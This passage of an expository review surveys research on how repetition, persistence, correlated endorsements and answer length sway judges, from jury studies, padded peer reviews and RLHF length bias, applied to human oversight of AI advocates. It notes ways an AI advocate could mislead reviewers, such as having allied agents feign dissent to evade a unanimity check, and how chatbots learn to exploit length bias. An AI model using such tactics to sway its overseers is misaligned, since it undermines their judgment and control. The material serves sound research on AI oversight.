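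A direct test would give judges a disputed question with a known answer and four identically worded endorsements. Three groups of judges would differ only in the source of the endorsements: four people, four unrelated models or four copies of one model. A fourth group would read the same endorsement four times from a single source, which would show how much of any effect is due to repetition.

### Telling the judge where each voice comes from

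When three more agents endorse the coding agent's change, a reviewer can't tell from their endorsements how much they add. To weigh them, the reviewer would need answers to these questions:

- Which model produced the endorsement, and with what instructions?
- Did it examine the change and run the tests, or only read a summary?
- Had it seen the other endorsements before giving its own?
- How many agents did the advocate ask, and who chose the ones that appear?
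- If it changed its mind, what new evidence did it have?

Knowing a model's name only partly answers the first question, because different models can make the same errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Using models from different companies doesn't settle the question either, since Hossain and colleagues found shared errors across providers.

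The third question is separate because agents with different training can still converge when each one adjusts its answer to what the others seem to think. Collecting their verdicts before they see one another's would prevent this, but it would not remove errors they already share.

Judges have to be told about shared origins at the right moment. The Princeton students could discount one person's repeated comments at first but not after five minutes of other reading, so a judge who reads such a note at the start of a long file may no longer take it into account when reaching a verdict. Even a well-timed note may not be enough. People in Yousif's third experiment identified the sources immediately before giving their ratings and were still swayed, as were Weaver's students who knew they were reading copies.

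An interface that shows which endorsements rest on the same summary could also print the shared claim only once. This would help because repetition has an effect even when everyone knows there is only one source, so correcting the false impression of independence isn't enough. If one of the agents had rerun the tests, the interface would list its result as a second finding, since merging it with the other endorsements would discard real evidence.

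The pattern of votes can also be informative. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. A reviewer who sees two objections among 20 therefore has little reason for alarm. Unanimous agreement can be more suspicious, because it looks the same whether everyone is right or wrong.

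Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a *dissent deficit*. Ten independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would all agree in about 35% of cases, and would do so five times in a row only about 0.5% of the time. If an advocate's ten allies all agree five times in a row, they probably aren't independent, unless the cases were easy. But an advocate that knows about this check can get around it by having a few allies object. So whoever runs the agents, not the advocate, should provide the record of where each endorsement came from.

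## Studies of mock and real juries

Jurors resemble the human judge of an AI debate more closely than the participants in most laboratory experiments do. Jurors are lay people who hear opposing advocates, cannot investigate the case themselves, and reach a binding verdict. They also have to agree with one another, so they face persistent argument from fellow jurors as well as from lawyers. Reviewers or debate judges who confer before ruling are in a similar position.

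In a mock-jury experiment, researchers can change one feature of a trial and keep the evidence the same. But Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues note in *The Hung Jury* that time limits often cut mock deliberations short, and that a person who goes along with the group in a mock trial might refuse if a real defendant's fate depended on it. Penrod, Linz and colleagues also caution in *The Science of Advocacy* that the volunteers are mostly students.

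Surveys of real jurors cover decisions with real stakes, but they depend on what jurors remember, or will admit, after the verdict. Statistical models can cover hundreds of trials, but researchers have to infer what happened in the jury room from the final vote and how long the jury took to reach it. Researchers also seldom know which verdict was correct in a real trial.

### Lawyers and witnesses who repeat a point

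There is little experimental evidence on repetition at trial. Johnston, Ambrosini and Losier (2021), in *The Impact of the Illusory Truth Effect and Location of Testimony*, wrote that nobody had tested the illusory-truth effect on jurors' decisions. They gave 100 Canadian students a seven-page account of a real double murder case in which the accused was named Kionke. Three of the four versions used the phrases "multiple stab wounds" and "Kionke was an unreliable witness" seven times each, either throughout the text, only in the first half, or only in the second half.

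Among students who took a side on guilt, 57% of the control group thought Kionke guilty, compared with 69%, 56% and 74% of the three groups that read the repeated phrases, or 66% of those three groups combined. The differences were not statistically significant, and an experiment would need more than 400 people in each group to detect a nine-point difference reliably. Johnston and colleagues still conclude in their abstract that repetition matters. Their best support is a borderline comparison in which 67% of students who read the repeats in the second half held Kionke responsible for all the stab wounds, compared with 36% of the control group, but these percentages are based on only 18 and 22 people.

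In one series of mock-juror experiments, people gave higher guilt ratings when two witnesses had identified the suspect than when one had, provided the identification procedure was clearly fair. Further witnesses made no significant difference. When the number of witnesses later fell, ratings stayed higher than those of people who had heard the lower number from the start. Leippe's *Influence of Eyewitness Nonidentifications on Mock-Juror Judgments of a Court Case* (1985) found that students convicted significantly less often when an eyewitness failed to identify the defendant as the robber. Mock jurors who give weight to a second witness may be reasoning correctly, because two eyewitnesses can be independent sources, unlike three agents who endorse a change after reading one summary.

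*Repeat After Me* (2022) describes a survey by the federal judge Amy St. Eve, in which real jurors complained that lawyers who kept repeating themselves were treating them as stupid. One complained of "Repeating of the question 304 times". But the survey didn't compare verdicts, and Koch and Zerback's newspaper experiment suggested that repetition may persuade people even while it irritates them.

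### From the first vote to the verdict

Persistence among jurors is better documented. The National Center for State Courts, a US research organisation, surveyed 3,497 jurors from 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Its report, *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002), compares each jury's first vote with its verdict.

In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues analysed answers from about 3,000 of these jurors and found that jurors were more likely to begin with a guilty vote when the evidence against the defendant was stronger. Penrod and colleagues write that they know of no social scientist who would dispute that evidence influences verdicts far more than all other factors combined. They expect courtroom tactics to matter most in close cases, and the small shifts in the trivia experiments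 give reason to expect the same.

The table shows the outcomes on the first charge, usually the most serious, for the 307 juries whose first vote is known:

| First vote | Acquitted | Hung | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong majority to acquit | 67 | 1 | 3 |
| Slight majority to acquit | 29 | 7 | 9 |
| Evenly split | 21 | 7 | 23 |
| Slight majority to convict | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| Strong majority to convict | 11 | 1 | 77 |

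A *hung jury* is one that cannot agree on a verdict. Abramson (2007), in *Anger at Angry Jurors*, points out that the published account doesn't define the strong majorities it describes. Elsewhere in their report, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues call 83% or more a large majority, which would be at least ten jurors out of twelve.

The initial majority usually prevailed. Of 89 juries with a strong majority to convict, 11 (12%) acquitted, and of 71 with a strong majority to acquit, 3 (4%) convicted. This difference suggests that a minority has an easier time arguing for acquittal, as some mock-jury experiments have found. But it could be due to chance, and it disappears among juries with a slight majority, where the minority won about a fifth of the time whether it favored conviction or acquittal.

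In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel carried out the classic study of American juries, which found that the minority eventually won in roughly one case in ten. They concluded that deliberation mattered little because the first vote predicted the verdict so well. But about a quarter of the jurors said they had changed their minds while deliberating, which suggests that deliberation mattered more. A jury can also keep the same majority while individual members switch sides in both directions.

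Hung juries rarely began with one stubborn juror facing eleven others. Only 2 of the 160 juries with a strong majority on the first vote hung on the first charge, compared with 23 of the other 147. In 18 of 43 hung juries, only one or two jurors were still in the minority at the end, but the first votes suggest that most of these holdouts had begun with more allies. Kalven and Zeisel had drawn the same conclusion from a smaller sample, writing that such holdouts needed "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations".

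Deadlock was more often due to weak evidence than to stubbornness. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues identified a main cause for 43 of the 46 juries that hung on at least one charge, and in 27 of them it was weak evidence. They never judged personal conflict to be the main cause, although it contributed in 13 cases. This part of the study was exploratory, and independent coders didn't check the classifications. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat every long disagreement among reviewers as obstinacy, because the reviewers may be correctly reporting that the case is unclear.

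### Jurors who gave in

A unanimous verdict can conceal disagreement. The survey also asked jurors what verdict they would have given if the decision had been entirely theirs. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, count 351 jurors whose private verdict differed from their jury's, or from the majority's if the jury hung. That is about 10% of jurors, spread across 38% of juries. (The abstract says that over a third of jurors dissented privately, but the figures in the article show that this is the share of juries.)

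Of these 351 dissenters, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out. Among those who privately favoured acquittal, 35% held out, compared with 12.5% of those who favoured conviction. Jurors may convict only if the evidence removes reasonable doubt, so a juror who still has doubts has a recognised reason to hold out.

Holdouts rated the strength of the prosecution's case at 2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 among the dissenters who gave in and 4.5 among the majority. The dissenters who gave in were less certain of their votes and found the case hardest to decide. Race, gender, education and age made no significant difference. Because jurors gave these ratings after the trial, some holdouts may have lowered their opinion of the evidence to justify holding out.

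Holdouts also reported that more time and effort went into persuading them, 6.3 out of 7 compared with 5.1 among the dissenters who gave in. A majority can stop pressing once a dissenter yields, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that pressure fails.

The 10% figure is uncertain because some jurors may have reported the opinion they held before deliberating, in which case those who were later persuaded would be counted as having caved in. A panel reviewing AI decisions could avoid this ambiguity by recording each member's private verdict before the discussion and again after the ruling. If the later private verdicts often differ from the official ones, the panel's agreement deserves less weight.

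### Minorities that keep saying the same thing

A dissenter who refuses to give in may sway the majority. In the best-known experiment on this, from 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed groups of six people 36 blue slides. Two members of each group were working for the researchers and called every slide green. The other four called slides green 8.4% of the time, and about a third of them did so at least once. When the two working for the researchers said "green" for only 24 of the 36 slides, the other four said it 1.25% of the time. In groups where nobody was working for the researchers, people said "green" 0.25% of the time.

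The minority also influenced people who hadn't openly agreed with it. When participants later judged shades between blue and green in private, those who had heard the consistent minority were more likely to call a shade green, including some who had never done so in front of the group.

This shows that insistence can work without argument, but the effect was small. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people facing a unanimous majority gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines roughly a third of the time.

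A 1974 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggests that repetition alone doesn't make a minority persuasive. It also used blue slides and two confederates. The confederates had little effect when they always said "green" or when they switched at random between "green" and "green-blue". But when they chose between the two answers according to the brightness of the slide, which made it look as though they were seeing something real, they swayed about a fifth of the other participants' responses.

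If the same holds for arguments, an advocate that refiles an identical request may be less dangerous than one that concedes small points and rewords its request while pressing for the same verdict. But naming colours is very different from reviewing evidence, and nobody in these experiments had to defend their answers.

### How majorities work on a holdout

Sundby's *War and Peace in the Jury Room* describes how majorities use their numbers and time in the jury room. It draws on interviews, averaging three hours each, with 152 jurors from 37 California cases. These juries had already convicted the defendant and had to choose between death and life in prison without parole. Only three of the 37 juries were unanimous on the first ballot.

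The jurors gave very similar accounts. Members of the majority first united around a common position, then isolated the holdouts and tried to show them the errors in their reasoning. The holdouts eventually changed their votes, often in great distress, and the majority comforted them afterwards. "These people were converted," one juror said of the holdouts. Finally, the jury prepared to announce its verdict in open court, and some juries rehearsed the moment when the judge asks each juror to confirm it.

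Sundby combined the California votes with those from 53 South Carolina cases:

| First-ballot votes for death | Death sentence | Life sentence | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 to 7 | 2 | 37 | 0 |

In 26 of the 35 cases in the top row, one to three jurors had not voted for death at first, and all of them eventually did. Fourteen of those cases were in South Carolina, where the judge must impose a life sentence if the jury can't agree. In each of the fourteen, a single juror could have prevented the death sentence by continuing to refuse, though the jurors may not have known it.

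Larger minorities succeeded more often. In California, all 14 juries in which at least five jurors first voted for life chose life. In two other cases, support for death grew to 9 of 12 jurors in one and 10 in the other, but the remaining jurors held out and eventually persuaded the rest. Sundby concludes that turning a jury usually takes about four dissenters rather than just one.

These figures can't show whether jurors were persuaded or pressured. Strong reasons for a death sentence would produce both a large majority on the first vote and a unanimous verdict, even if nobody wore anyone down. The interviews are better evidence of pressure, but they rely on memories of emotional events. The jurors were also making a moral choice about punishment, whereas an AI reviewer often has to settle a question of fact.

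### Telling a deadlocked jury to keep trying

Sometimes the judge adds to the pressure. When an American jury reports that it can't agree, the judge may give an *Allen charge*, an instruction to continue deliberating, named after an 1896 Supreme Court case. The traditional version asks jurors in the minority to consider whether their doubts are reasonable when so many others don't share them.

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found 65 juries that had told the judge they were having trouble reaching a verdict. Judges sent 58 of them back to continue deliberating. Ten of the 20 juries that received an Allen charge reached a verdict on every count, as did 8 of the 16 that received no assistance. These rates suggest that the instruction made little difference, but the samples are small, and judges may have given it to the juries that seemed most divided.

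The instruction could affect who gives way even if it doesn't produce more verdicts. In a 1990 experiment by Saul Kassin, Vicki Smith and William Tulloch, mock jurors who believed they were deadlocked exchanged notes with supposed fellow jurors. After an Allen charge, jurors in the minority felt more pressure and were more likely to change their votes, while those in the majority felt less pressure. The instruction contained no new evidence, so the researchers were measuring the effect of an authority's insistence.

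A company might reproduce this effect by sending a split decision back with a note that most reviewers favour approval. It would be more neutral to ask both sides to name the fact they disagree about and the evidence that would settle it.

If a jury remains deadlocked, the prosecution may try the case again before new jurors, so a holdout may only delay a conviction. The number of retrials has no set limit, although some courts have held that the constitutional right to due process limits it.

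### A model of growing stubbornness

Most real jury deliberations can't be observed, but the final votes and the time taken give some clues about how jurors reach a decision. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (Burghardt, Rand and Girvan, 2017; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2019) compared several models with records of civil trials, mainly from Oregon and California. In the best model, jurors tend to follow the majority, but they become less willing to change their minds the longer they have held an opinion.

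The model advances one minute at a time:

1. It picks a juror at random, who reconsiders with probability 1 − s, where s is the juror's stubbornness.
2. A juror who reconsiders adopts the majority's view with probability p and the minority's with probability 1 − p. If p is above 0.5, the jury shows *herding*.
3. The jury may then stop. Once it has enough votes for a verdict, it becomes more likely to do so as the majority grows.

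If a juror has held the same opinion for τ minutes, stubbornness is roughly

s = μτ,

where μ is the rate at which it grows. With an invented rate of 0.01 per minute, a juror who has held an opinion for 50 minutes will reconsider half the time when picked. After 100 minutes, the juror will never reconsider. Stubbornness grows more slowly while the jury lacks the votes for a verdict, as if jurors were trying to avoid a deadlock.

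The model fit the records worse when the researchers removed either herding or growing stubbornness. Models in which jurors voted independently also fit worse, except for one group of long trials before twelve-person juries in California. Herding was stronger in six-person juries than in twelve-person ones. If the same is true of AI oversight, a panel of three reviewers may be especially prone to follow the early majority.

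In this model, an advocate gains most by winning jurors over early, because early supporters attract others and become harder to win back. Letting one side speak or circulate a summary first could therefore matter more than how often that side speaks later. The survey of felony juries slightly supports this, since hung juries had taken their first vote a little earlier than the others. But existing disagreement could also have led those juries to vote early.

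Burghardt and colleagues never observed anyone changing their mind, which is the weakness of their model. Jurors in the same trial hear the same evidence, so they may agree because the case is clear, and that agreement can look like herding. The researchers compared trials of similar length that had juries of the same size, but the strength of the evidence can still differ greatly between such trials.

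### Unanimity and majority rule

A jury that needs only ten of twelve votes may stop listening to the last two jurors. If the verdict must be unanimous, the other ten have to persuade them or the jury has to report that it can't agree. The Supreme Court allowed Oregon and Louisiana to accept majority verdicts in felony trials in 1972, then reversed itself in 2020. Many states still allow such verdicts in civil trials.

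*Inside the Jury* (1983) reports an experiment in which Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed 69 twelve-person mock juries the same filmed murder trial. Juries that needed eight votes for a verdict deliberated for an average of 75 minutes, those that needed ten took 103 minutes, and those that needed all twelve took 138. Because the researchers assigned the voting rules and every jury saw the same trial, differences between cases can't explain these times. Hans and colleagues add that majority-rule juries examine the evidence less thoroughly, so their verdicts aren't simply what unanimous juries would have decided without the holdouts.

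Majority rule should produce fewer hung juries, because about 42% of hung juries ended with only one or two dissenters, both in Kalven and Zeisel's data and in the later survey. Kalven and Zeisel found that Oregon and Louisiana, which allowed majority verdicts, had about half the hung-jury rate of other states. But those two states contributed only 64 trials, so the comparison depends on about two hung juries.

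Majority rule removes a small minority's chance to make its case to people who must listen. If the 160 strong first-vote majorities in the four-court survey were all large enough for a ten-vote verdict, each jury could have stopped immediately under majority rule. If they had, 14 would have given the opposite of their eventual verdict. Those reversals may have been corrections or mistakes, since nobody knows the right answer.

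For AI oversight, the better rule depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. If five reviewers must all approve a risky software change, and it stays blocked otherwise, an advocate has to win over every reviewer, so one informed objector can stop the change. If keeping the block also required unanimity, disagreement would leave the case open and give the advocate another chance. The South Carolina cases show that a safe default isn't enough, because holdouts may still give in. Reviewers also need to know that they are allowed to end in disagreement and that the default will then apply.

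### Longer deliberation and accuracy

Long deliberations are usually a sign of disagreement. The hung juries in the four-court survey deliberated for about twice as long as those that reached a verdict. In the civil trials that Burghardt and colleagues studied, deliberations were longest when the final vote was divided, at around 30% or 60% for the plaintiff. Deliberation time also grew with roughly the square root of the trial's length, so juries deliberated about twice as long after a trial that was four times as long. A simple comparison of quick and slow verdicts would therefore mostly compare easy cases with hard ones.

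Researchers cannot check verdicts against a known right answer, so they sometimes ask the trial judge for a private verdict and compare it with the jury's. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues did this with the four-court trials in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005). But agreement with the judge is at best a rough measure of accuracy, because the judge can also be wrong and may know facts that the jury never heard.

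Extra time can improve a verdict when jurors use it to pool what they remember and correct each other's errors. It can also produce agreement without making the verdict more accurate. Suppose seven jurors are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes. The majority on their first vote is right 71% of the time. If the minority then gives in only because it is outnumbered, the jury becomes unanimous but is still right only 71% of the time.

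Anyone who sees only the final vote will be too confident. Seven jurors who agreed independently would be right about 94% of the time, but a first vote of 5 to 2 justifies only 77% confidence, and 4 to 3 only 60%. If a panel reports its first vote along with its verdict, others can see how much of the agreement came from independent judgment. Its members can also explain what new evidence or argument changed their minds.

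## Experiments and preference data from raters, crowd workers and reviewers

A trial record can't show whether a long argument won because of its length or its content. To separate the two, researchers have to give some readers a short version of a text and others a long version. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

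### Padded reviews

Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews that scientists had written of conference papers and padded them by hand, raising the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any new assessment. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the reviewed paper's abstract, and wrote out the text of multiple-choice questions from the review form.

The 458 evaluators had all worked as reviewers or senior reviewers at the conference, but not on these papers. Each had access to the paper, read either the original or the padded version of one review, and rated that review's quality from 1 to 7. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on average (4.29 versus 3.73).

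The researchers also paired each score for a padded review with each score for its original and calculated how often the padded version scored higher, counting ties as half. This proportion, called τ (tau), would be 0.5 if length had no effect. It was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), so padding one of two otherwise equal reviews would raise its chance of scoring higher by 14 percentage points. The estimate for wordiness in the detective-story debates was similar in size but less certain.

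Evaluators also rated four specific qualities, each on a five-point scale. Padding raised the score for coverage by 0.83 points, although the padded reviews covered nothing the originals left out. Constructiveness rose by 0.37 points, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding by 0.25. Asking judges to score separate criteria therefore doesn't remove length bias.

Experience did little, if anything, to reduce the bias toward padded reviews. Senior reviewers, who oversee the assessment of many papers, scored padded reviews 0.39 points higher, while ordinary reviewers scored them 0.58 points higher. But only 124 senior reviewers took part, and τ was nearly the same in both groups (0.61 and 0.65), so Goldberg and colleagues treat the effects as similar.

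The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and their ratings had no consequences. People might read more carefully when something depends on the result, but a personal stake can introduce a different, larger bias. In another part of the study, authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points lower when the reviewer recommended rejection, even among reviews of similar length that other people had rated about equally.

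### Adding length to a model of preferences

People who rate chatbots usually compare two different answers, rather than a padded answer and its original, so the longer one may deserve to win. Ordinary reviews also differ in more than length. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a set of 50 reviews, length had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings of how well the reviewer supported their claims. The correlation was 0.33 in a set of 509 reviews rated on a similar quality. Longer reviews may deserve some of their higher ratings. When an AI model sorted reviews from another conference into adequate and deficient ones, a sample of the adequate reviews averaged 367 words and a sample of the deficient ones averaged 308.

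Researchers usually estimate length bias with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a quality score q and converts the difference between two scores into a probability. They add a term for length:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + θL).

Here σ again converts log-odds into a probability. L is 1 if A is much longer than B, −1 if B is much longer, and 0 otherwise. θ is the length bias. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a version that uses the exact difference in length and estimates θ for each grader as well as the group's average. Comparing the model's fit with and without the length term shows whether there is any bias to correct.

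Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 60 times. The quality scores cancel, so the bias toward longer answers is θ = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Now suppose the answers may differ in quality and raters choose the longer one 73 times, so the log-odds are about 1. This result fits equally well if the answers are equally good and θ is 1, if the longer ones are better by 1 and θ is 0, or if they are better by 0.6 and θ is 0.4.

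More ratings of the same kind can't show whether raters pick long answers out of bias or because those answers are better. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that if every rater's bias goes up by some amount and the quality of long answers goes down by the same amount, the model predicts the same choices. The ratings do reveal differences in bias between raters. If one rater picks the longer answer 60% of the time and another picks it 80% of the time on the same kind of pairs, their bias terms (θ) differ by 0.98. But the ratings can't show whether the first rater is unbiased or both are biased.

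Researchers therefore need information from outside the ratings. They can change the length of an answer without changing its content, as in the NeurIPS experiment. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest using a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased, but such people are hard to find if most readers share the bias.

### How much raters favour longer answers

Ferrara and colleagues applied their method to MultiPref, a public collection of about 30,800 judgments by 227 people. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The long answer won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. This figure counts every win by a long answer as bias. When the researchers estimated the bias while training a model, θ was between 0.69 and 0.81, which would give the longer of two equally good answers a 67 to 69% chance of winning. This estimate still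 assumes that the model should keep the answer length it had before training.

Other data suggest a smaller bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a widely studied set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs. We would expect a lower figure than MultiPref's because this one includes pairs of nearly equal length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report that in the same Anthropic data, length had only a weak effect by itself, as did the other simple features they examined, and that combinations of features mattered more.

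In medicine, the preference for length may be riskier. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in pairwise comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer. They also tended to be less safe, in both short and long cases.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how an answer's length affects experts' judgments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs. The lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also usually longer. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the best ones, and asked returning lawyers to judge 300 of the new pairs.

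The researchers assumed that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, when the better answer is longer, length accounts for about 66% of its advantage over an even chance. For example, if the better answer wins 67% of the time when it is longer, 17 points above chance, length accounts for about 11 of those points and everything else for 6. If the weaker answer were longer, the better one would win only about 45% of the time (50 + 6 − 11).

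Yang, Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, because good legal work often has to cover exceptions and details. Rewriting a weak answer at greater length may also have improved it. Goldberg and colleagues avoided that problem by padding with empty text. Still, the lawyers took a median of less than two minutes per comparison, which left them little time to check whether the extra text was useful.

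### What training does with a small bias

Training can magnify even a modest bias. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the chatbot for departing from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, then in the ideal solution a reward advantage of r multiplies an answer's odds by

e^(r/β).

Raters who choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time give it an advantage of 0.41. With β = 0.1, the value Zhao and colleagues used in part of their work, a chatbot that at first gave both answers equally often would come to give the longer one about 58 times as often as the shorter one. Real training stops well short of this, but the calculation shows why a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

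Ferrara and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated raters, whose biases they could set. They ended each answer with a signature and had most of the raters favour names from one group. When two answers differed only in the name, the raters overall chose the one signed with a name from that group about 67% of the time. After the researchers applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on raters' choices without a separate reward model, the group's share of the model's signatures rose from 52% to 99%.

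With the real MultiPref ratings, DPO lengthened a small model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words) and a larger model's from 310 to 378. But training doesn't always magnify a bias. The raters favoured formatted text, such as headings and lists, about as strongly as they favoured length, yet training barely changed how often either model used it. Developers therefore can't tell from the ratings alone which biases a model will adopt, and have to check the trained model as well.

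### Confident answers

Like length, assertiveness can make an answer seem better than it is. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) instructed chatbots to answer more or less assertively, and compared the errors that crowd workers noticed with those that experts found. The crowd workers missed some factual errors and inconsistencies overall, but they missed more when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious.

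They also underestimated how repetitive assertive or complex answers were. People sometimes resist repetition once they notice it, so an advocate that repeats itself in a confident tone may escape that resistance.

Raters can infer almost nothing about how certain a model is from how assertive its answers sound. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an automatic measure of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.55 with how assertive people found the answers, but only 0.06 with the model's internal certainty.

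In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues reported that longer explanations made users more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. This is another drawback of weighting raters by their confidence.

### Crowd workers who argue about labels

In ordinary crowdsourcing, several workers label each item independently and the majority decides. Some systems let the workers argue first, which has much the same benefits and risks as jury deliberation.

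MicroTalk, a 2016 system, asks some workers to justify their labels and others to reconsider theirs after reading an opposing justification. Nobody can reply, so persistence can't help. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which workers discuss an item over several turns and respond to each other's specific reasons. On a difficult language task, these discussions raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, more than a single-exchange system did. On a task with many possible answers, accuracy rose by 32.1 points to 98.8%.

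An average gain doesn't show how many workers gave up a correct answer. A gain of 16.7 points might mean that 17% of answers changed from wrong to right and almost none changed back, or that 27% improved and 10% got worse. Such losses could only have been small in the second task, where accuracy started at 66.7% and only 1.2% of answers were wrong at the end. Even if all of those wrong answers had started out right, workers would have lost at most about 2% of their correct answers.

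Cicero's designers used instructions with built-in checks to keep out people who hadn't understood the task, and a training exercise to teach workers to recognise and write good justifications. Neither measure specifically targets persistence, but they should still make it less effective, because a worker who can tell a good reason from a bad one has less cause to yield when the bad one is repeated.

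These workers were also arguing for labels they had chosen themselves. Many would presumably concede once they saw their mistake, whereas an advocate with an assigned side has no reason to stop. Researchers could test whether discussion still produces accurate labels with such an advocate by secretly assigning some workers to defend a wrong label and varying the number of turns. If accuracy fell as the turns increased, the extra turns would be helping the advocate mislead workers more than they helped workers find the right label.

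A later study, *Judgment Sieve* (2023), separated the people who argued from the people who gave the final labels. In one condition, groups of four workers discussed examples for an hour, and the researchers turned the results into guidelines. Other workers then used the guidelines to label items. A persistent worker could influence the wording of a guideline but couldn't press an individual labeller who disagreed. However, an error in a guideline could affect everyone who follows it.

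### Correcting for length

Developers comparing chatbots can estimate the effect of answer length and remove it from the result. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one such measure, the *length-controlled win rate*, which Dubois and others introduced in 2024. For example, if a new chatbot wins 65% of its comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.62. If longer answers account for 0.40 of this in the fitted model, 0.22 remains, and the corrected win rate is 55%.

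This correction made the scores harder to raise through wordiness and brought them closer to the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. Those users may favour longer answers too, which weakens the agreement as evidence for the correction. The correction also removes the benefit of length even when the extra text was useful.

Researchers can also balance the comparisons. One benchmark matches the lengths of the answers before comparing them. In a training set where the longer answer wins 58 of 100 pairs, a developer could discard 16 of those wins so that long and short answers win equally often. But the longer answer would be better in some of the discarded pairs, so the developer would also lose good evidence.

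Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each extra word is simpler, but it assumes every word has the same effect on the score. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Scores rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long answers. A fixed penalty is therefore likely to be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones. The researchers instead trained the reward model to produce scores that didn't follow the predicted curve.

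The corrected reward model predicted human choices less well when people had preferred the longer answer and better when they had preferred the shorter one. Its overall accuracy fell slightly, but the correction may still have worked. Always picking the longer answer would match people's choices 58% of the time in this dataset, regardless of what the answers said. If the raters are biased toward length, a corrected model has to disagree with them in some cases.

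The direction of the bias can also vary. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Four did better when the correct solution was concise. One picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. A length penalty would have made that model worse. A correction based on the model's own bias raised its accuracy to 75.5% when the correct solution was verbose and left it almost unchanged when the correct solution was concise.

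Ferrara and colleagues compared several ways to correct for length bias during training on the MultiPref ratings. Their own method, which estimates the bias and excludes it from what the chatbot learns, removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused. An existing method that adjusts for length directly removed 77 to 89%. To check whether either method had overcorrected, the researchers tested how well each trained model predicted people's choices in new pairs of answers. A model that still favours length predicts better when the answers differ in length, because the raters favour length too. The model trained with the direct adjustment predicted worse in those cases, which the researchers take as a sign that it had begun to favour short answers.

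### Instructions, criteria and training for raters

Getting raters to judge more accurately in the first place would avoid these statistical problems, but there is less evidence about how to do it. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) ask raters to score each answer on a five-point scale from succinct to verbose, relative to what the user asked for. Researchers can use this separate score to correct for length. But the guidelines tell raters to call an answer verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from valuable detail, so the score doesn't identify padding. It would be better to ask raters whether they could delete a third of the answer without losing anything useful.

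A detailed checklist might also make raters look past length. Yang, Chen and colleagues had lawyers score some answers against criteria that other lawyers had written for each task. The scores favored the answer intended to be better only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for direct comparisons, and scoring took more than twice as long. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria ended in a tie. This shows that a checklist can discard useful judgment along with bias, but not that direct comparisons measured quality better, since length influenced them.

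Another possibility is to check the reasoning automatically. Mori and colleagues built a measure that identifies the claims in a review, looks for evidence for each, and uses AI models to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. When the researchers added AI-written summaries to 1,000 reviews, the average length rose from 337 to 572 words, but the average score rose only from 0.26 to 0.27. A version that multiplied the score by the word count rose by about two thirds.

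In the larger dataset, however, the measure that resisted padding correlated with human ratings at only 0.18, compared with 0.33 for length alone. This could mean that the raters were rewarding length or that the measure missed much of what makes a review good. A model trained on the human ratings matched them better, with a correlation of 0.49, but it didn't score reviews labeled adequate above those labeled deficient. Those labels also came from an AI model, so they can't establish which explanation is right. If the raters are biased toward length, agreement with their ratings is a poor test of a measure meant to correct for that bias.

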